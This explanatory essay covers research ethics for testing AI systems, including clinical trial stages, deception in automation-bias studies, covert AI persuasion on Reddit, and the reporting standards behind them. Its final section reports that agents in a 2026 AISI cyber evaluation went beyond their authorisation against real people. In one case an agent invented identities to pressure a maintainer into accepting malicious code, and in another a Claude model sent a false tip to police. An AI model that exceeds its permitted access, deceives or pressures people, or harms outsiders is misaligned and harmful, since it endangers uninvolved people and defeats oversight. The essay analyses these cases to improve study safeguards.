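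A silent trial, in which the system runs but doctors don't see its output, is a better test of AI that provides information than of AI that makes decisions. Researchers can check later whether an infant had a blockage, but they can't observe what a dose would have done to a patient who never received it. They also can't learn how doctors would respond to the output.

Hiding the output also gives researchers a duty to step in when they see an obvious emergency. If the software flags a patient whom no doctor has noticed, nobody yet knows whether the alarm deserves attention, so hiding it doesn't deprive the patient of a proven benefit. But a researcher who is watching live and sees a blood pressure of 50 over 30 doesn't need the software to recognise an emergency, and should call the ward even if that spoils the patient's data for the study. Researchers could avoid this dilemma by reading the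 output only afterwards, but then they would notice every emergency too late to help.

In the next stage, a small number of staff see the output and can act on it. Researchers check whether the staff use the system as its designers expected and whether anything dangerous happens. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for reporting these early live studies, has 17 items specific to AI. Researchers following it should report who the users were, how they learned to use the system, how often they agreed with it, and what errors and harms occurred.

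Two related guidelines from 2020 cover larger trials, which often assign patients at random to care with or without the software. SPIRIT-AI applies to the trial plan and CONSORT-AI to the final report. Under both, researchers should identify the version of the software, explain how they handle poor or missing data, state what expertise users need, and describe how the output contributes to decisions. They should also analyse the software's errors or justify not doing so. Readers can use these details to work out how far the software informed decisions or made them, regardless of how its makers describe it.

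None of these guidelines sets a level of accuracy that software must reach before it moves to the next stage. Researchers could follow all of them and still be describing a dangerous system, so they and their committee have to choose the threshold themselves.

| Stage | Purpose | What researchers should show before the next stage | Who can stop a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Test accuracy on current patients | The output is accurate enough, including for the groups most at risk | Nobody needs to, because staff don't see it |
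| Advice | Learn how staff use the output | Patients do no worse, and staff rarely have to block a dangerous suggestion | The doctor or nurse |
| Supervised action | Test the software, device and safeguards together | Limits and alarms work, and serious harm is rare | A person watching, or a built-in limit |

American rules on device studies also depend on risk. Some studies of diagnostic devices are exempt from most of these rules, provided that the test is non-invasive and staff confirm its result with an established method. A study that poses no serious risk needs a committee's approval and the participants' consent. A "significant risk" study also needs the FDA's approval. The company classifies the study first, the committee can disagree, and the FDA makes the final decision. Because the rules depend on how a study uses a device, a study of sepsis software could be exempt if doctors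 confirm every result, but a study of the same software could pose a significant risk if its alarm starts a drug.

### Insulin that software first suggests and then delivers

Too much insulin can kill within hours, which makes it a good test of these stages. Suppose a hospital has software that calculates doses for patients with diabetes. In the silent trial, it calculates a dose each time a nurse gives one, and specialists later judge whether the hidden dose would have been dangerous. If they find no dangerous dose among n, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. A rate of p would produce no dangerous doses with probability

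(1 − p)ⁿ

which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. To show that fewer than 1 dose in 1,000 is dangerous, the hospital needs about 3,000 doses without a dangerous one. The calculation assumes that the doses are independent, so 300 doses from each of ten patients would be much weaker evidence than one from each of 3,000.

Now suppose the true rate of dangerous doses is 1 in 2,000. In the advice stage, 100 patients each get four doses a day for ten days, so the software suggests about two dangerous doses out of 4,000. If nurses catch 80% of these, an average of 0.4 get through. If the software then controls the pump for another 4,000 doses, about two get through. A cap on dose size might block three-quarters of the dangerous ones and reduce the average to 0.5, close to the 0.4 with nurses. But a cap can't block a normal-sized dose that is dangerous because the patient has just skipped lunch.

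The hospital shouldn't automate the pump just because no patient was harmed during the advice stage. The software may never have suggested a dangerous dose, or it may have suggested four and the nurses caught them all. The hospital could tell which happened by checking how many suggestions the nurses rejected and why.

Trials have had good results with both kinds of insulin software. *Insulin dose optimization using an automated artificial intelligence-based decision support system in youths with type 1 diabetes* (Nimri and colleagues, 2020) compared software with specialist doctors for adjusting the insulin of 108 young people over six months. Patients' blood sugar was in the target range about 50% of the time with the software and 52% with the doctors, which was close enough to meet the trial's standard for the software being no worse.

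*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown et al., 2019) tested a pump that adjusted insulin automatically. Among 168 people, those with the automatic system went from spending 61% of their time in the target blood sugar range to 71%, while the others, who had a pump and a glucose sensor without automatic control, stayed at 59%. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar. These pumps make frequent small adjustments, so a single error does less harm than one large wrong injection, although a faulty sensor can cause the same error repeatedly.

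### Wrong advice on purpose

Laboratory studies of automation bias need mistakes, which hospital trials try to prevent. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023), participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars. They judged whether to land a probe, saw whether an "AI Mission Computer" agreed, and made a final choice. The researchers presented the computer as intelligent but had fixed all its answers beforehand. Its verdicts on the landing path were always right for 90 people and right 60% of the time for another 90, who didn't know the condition under which it failed.

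Srivastava and Feigh (2024), in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, later added one-sentence explanations. These always supported the advice. When the advice was wrong, they cited measurements that were ambiguous or contradicted it.

The Belmont commission accepted that researchers sometimes have to withhold information, but set three conditions. Withholding it must be necessary for the study, no risk that is more than minimal may be hidden, and the researchers must have an adequate plan to debrief participants (tell them the truth afterwards) where appropriate. Researchers must also answer direct questions truthfully, and may not conceal something just to avoid inconvenience.

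Fixing the answers in advance meets the first condition fairly easily. If a real program were wrong in one case out of 50, someone who made ten landings would have about an 82% chance of never seeing a mistake. Researchers using a real program also couldn't ensure that everyone saw the same mistake. The claim that the computer was intelligent is harder to justify. Skitka's students, for example, knew that their flying aid could be wrong, and many still followed it. But some research questions require people to believe they are working with a real AI system, because they might treat an obvious script differently.

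The second condition depends on the task. An experiment about an imaginary Mars probe puts no real probe at risk. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) hid part of the set-up from 2,012 people choosing an e-book, and about the worst likely result was a disappointing book. A study that gives doctors wrong medical advice is riskier, even if every patient is imaginary, because a doctor may remember the advice when treating real patients. The debriefing in such a study should identify and correct each false statement.

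Payment can turn the deception into a financial loss. Suppose a study pays $1 for each correct choice, and its aid is wrong in four of ten cases. A participant who always follows the aid earns $6, while one who checks carefully might earn $9. The bonus gives people a reason to take the task seriously, but the trusting participant earns $3 less because of the researchers' deception. The researchers can fix this by paying everyone the maximum at the end, but announcing it at the start would remove the incentive.

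### Hidden people and hidden sensors

A study can also deceive people about who is answering them. In the early 1980s, before anyone could build a good "listening typewriter", IBM researchers tested the idea by having a hidden typist type what people dictated. Designers call this a Wizard of Oz study. It can be safer than testing a real AI system, because the hidden person can hold back a dangerous reply. But people who think only a machine is listening may mention a debt or an illness they would not tell a stranger about. The researchers should therefore reveal the hidden person afterwards and offer to delete the record.

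Researchers also do the reverse and present AI as human. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy* describes an experiment on attitudes to immigration in which one group talked to a chatbot posing as a human and another to a chatbot that identified itself as AI. Comparing the groups shows whether the label matters, but it requires deceiving the first group.

Sensors raise a further problem, because people who could refuse to answer a question can't keep their pupils still. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), 24 people in virtual reality each had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their views. After the first two, the experimenter announced that the chatbot would now use readings of their pulse and pupils. If it had already been doing so, as the title implies, the announcement was misleading. A university committee had approved the study, and the researchers debriefed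 the participants afterwards and gave each an A$20 gift card.

### AI that makes a participant's choices

An experiment with an AI that makes decisions can affect people's earnings without deceiving them. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) had 2,905 people play five two-player games for money. In each interaction, one of the two players had "AI support", which meant that ChatGPT made the choice for the player instead of giving advice. In some groups this happened at random half of the time, and in others it happened when the player delegated the choice. The researchers picked one of 14 interactions for each pair of players and paid both players according to its result.

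One of the games was a prisoner's dilemma. Both players got 5 units if they both cooperated and 3 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player got 1 and the other got 8. ChatGPT always cooperated, and people cooperated with it 49% of the time. A player whose choice it took over could therefore expect

0.49 × 5 + 0.51 × 1 = 2.96 units

A player who refused to cooperate could have expected a payoff of 5.45. ChatGPT's choice was more generous to the other player, but it risked the money of a participant who might have chosen differently. Participants in such a study therefore have to consent to the possibility that the AI will be generous at their expense.

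People also treated the AI worse than they treated each other, although a real person received whatever it earned. They cooperated with humans 57% of the time in this game, and across all five games expected payoffs were 6% lower when people responded to the AI. Players delegated 38% of their choices when the other player would know and 42% when they wouldn't. When people couldn't tell whether they faced a human or the AI, they behaved much as they did towards humans.

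The study's participants gave their consent, received information about ChatGPT with examples of its output, and answered questions that checked their understanding. Those who couldn't see whether the other player had delegated a choice still knew that the player might have done so. For many studies that need secrecy, the Belmont commission similarly recommended telling volunteers that some features will stay hidden.

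### Covert persuasion on Reddit

An AI system that only writes messages can still wrong people badly. According to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment between November 2024 and March 2025 on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The Decoder reported that accounts run by AI posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", which users award to comments that change their view. The users didn't know they were in an experiment, but the researchers had told the AI that the users had consented.

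Readers of the AI-generated comments on Reddit were free to disagree, but some comments misrepresented who was speaking. A moderator told Retraction Watch that the accounts had posed as a black man and as a survivor of sexual assault (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* explains that the ethics committee had approved arguments based on values. The researchers then began to personalise the replies using guesses about each user's age, race, gender, politics and location, without going back to the committee.

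The best case for the experiment is that covert AI campaigns are a real danger, and people who know they are in a study may argue differently. The risk to each user was also probably small. But Samia Hurst, a bioethicist quoted by Horizons, says that participants are providing a service and have to be informed of even low risks. Other methods were also available. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the same forum, so it didn't have to experiment on anyone without consent. That method can't show how people respond in a live argument, but researchers could have openly recruited Reddit users for a live study.

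The method also limited what anyone could learn. Pursuit criticises the study for not controlling for bots, deleted posts or the way the forum awards deltas. This weakens the ethical case for the study too, because the value of the results would have to justify the deception.

The committee had warned that the study would be exceptionally challenging and recommended changes, but the university told 404 Media that the committee's decisions weren't legally binding (*Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*). The researchers didn't follow the recommendations, and the study's leader received a formal warning, according to Retraction Watch. The researchers decided not to publish. Swissinfo reported that the committee planned stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before experiments on them.

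### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

A later experiment tested covert persuasion on people who had at least joined a study. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. One group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, without revealing that aim. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

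Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The size of the shift matters when a committee weighs harm. But someone misled for eight weeks can still complain of disrespect even if their opinion never moved, because a tool they used for their own purposes was secretly set up to persuade them.

The committee also has to judge the risk before anyone knows the result, and other experiments give reason for caution. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. Those participants ended up with less money, although it went to a good cause.

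Telling people that they are talking to an AI does little to protect them from being persuaded by it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a persuasive chatbot about a policy. The chatbot moved their views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale when it had no label and by 13.1 points when it was prominently labelled as AI. Almost everyone had recognised it as AI anyway. The shift fell to 6.3 points when a notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the side it was told to argue for and the order to hide its goal.

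A consent form that mentions only "a conversation with an AI" leaves out the fact that matters most to participants. But including that fact roughly halves the effect the researchers want to measure. The Belmont commission allowed incomplete disclosure for situations like this, which make debriefing especially important.

There is some evidence that debriefing can work. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instructed language models to argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could both raise and lower belief, and later corrections reversed the increase. However, a correction only helps people who receive it, and on Reddit many people may have read the AI's comments without replying. The researchers had no way to find them.

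### Outsiders harmed or put at risk in AI evaluations

The chatbots in these experiments could affect people only by talking to them, but AI agents under test can also affect people outside the study. On July 28, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving its systems. It had been running a cybersecurity exercise in which agents tried to solve a challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of their safety filters to see the most they could do.

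In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into approving it. A human reviewer rejected the code. Agents also sent people harmful files and left instructions that other agents later used. AISI found no evidence of real harm.

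The volunteers and professionals who maintain such projects had not agreed to take part in any test, yet in the most serious case one of them provided the safeguard that worked. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had gone unnoticed for three days because nobody was monitoring the agents as they ran. If the model had only been able to answer questions, its plan to fool the maintainer would have stayed on the institute's computers unless a person had chosen to carry it out.

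The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. The Belmont commission's question about necessity applies here, because the testers could have downloaded most tools in advance or provided a copy of the sites the agents needed. Ethics committees generally don't review such tests, because the researchers are studying software. The committees may also lack the technical knowledge to judge them. But a reviewer who asked which outsiders the agents could reach and who would be watching would have found both weaknesses.

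AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and now requires testers to justify access each time. It is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It is also adding checks that each task can be solved in the intended way, because faulty instructions had led some agents to conclude wrongly that their task couldn't be. Blocking matters more than warning the model. The institute reported in October that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make attacks less frequent when it replayed the scenario.

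Other developers have had similar problems. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that OpenAI disclosed a security incident that July and that Anthropic disclosed three from its own cybersecurity evaluations. In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

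In one of these cases, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Testers can't debrief a police force in the usual sense, but they can quickly tell it that the information is false. The police learned of this tip about two months later and called the delay unacceptable.
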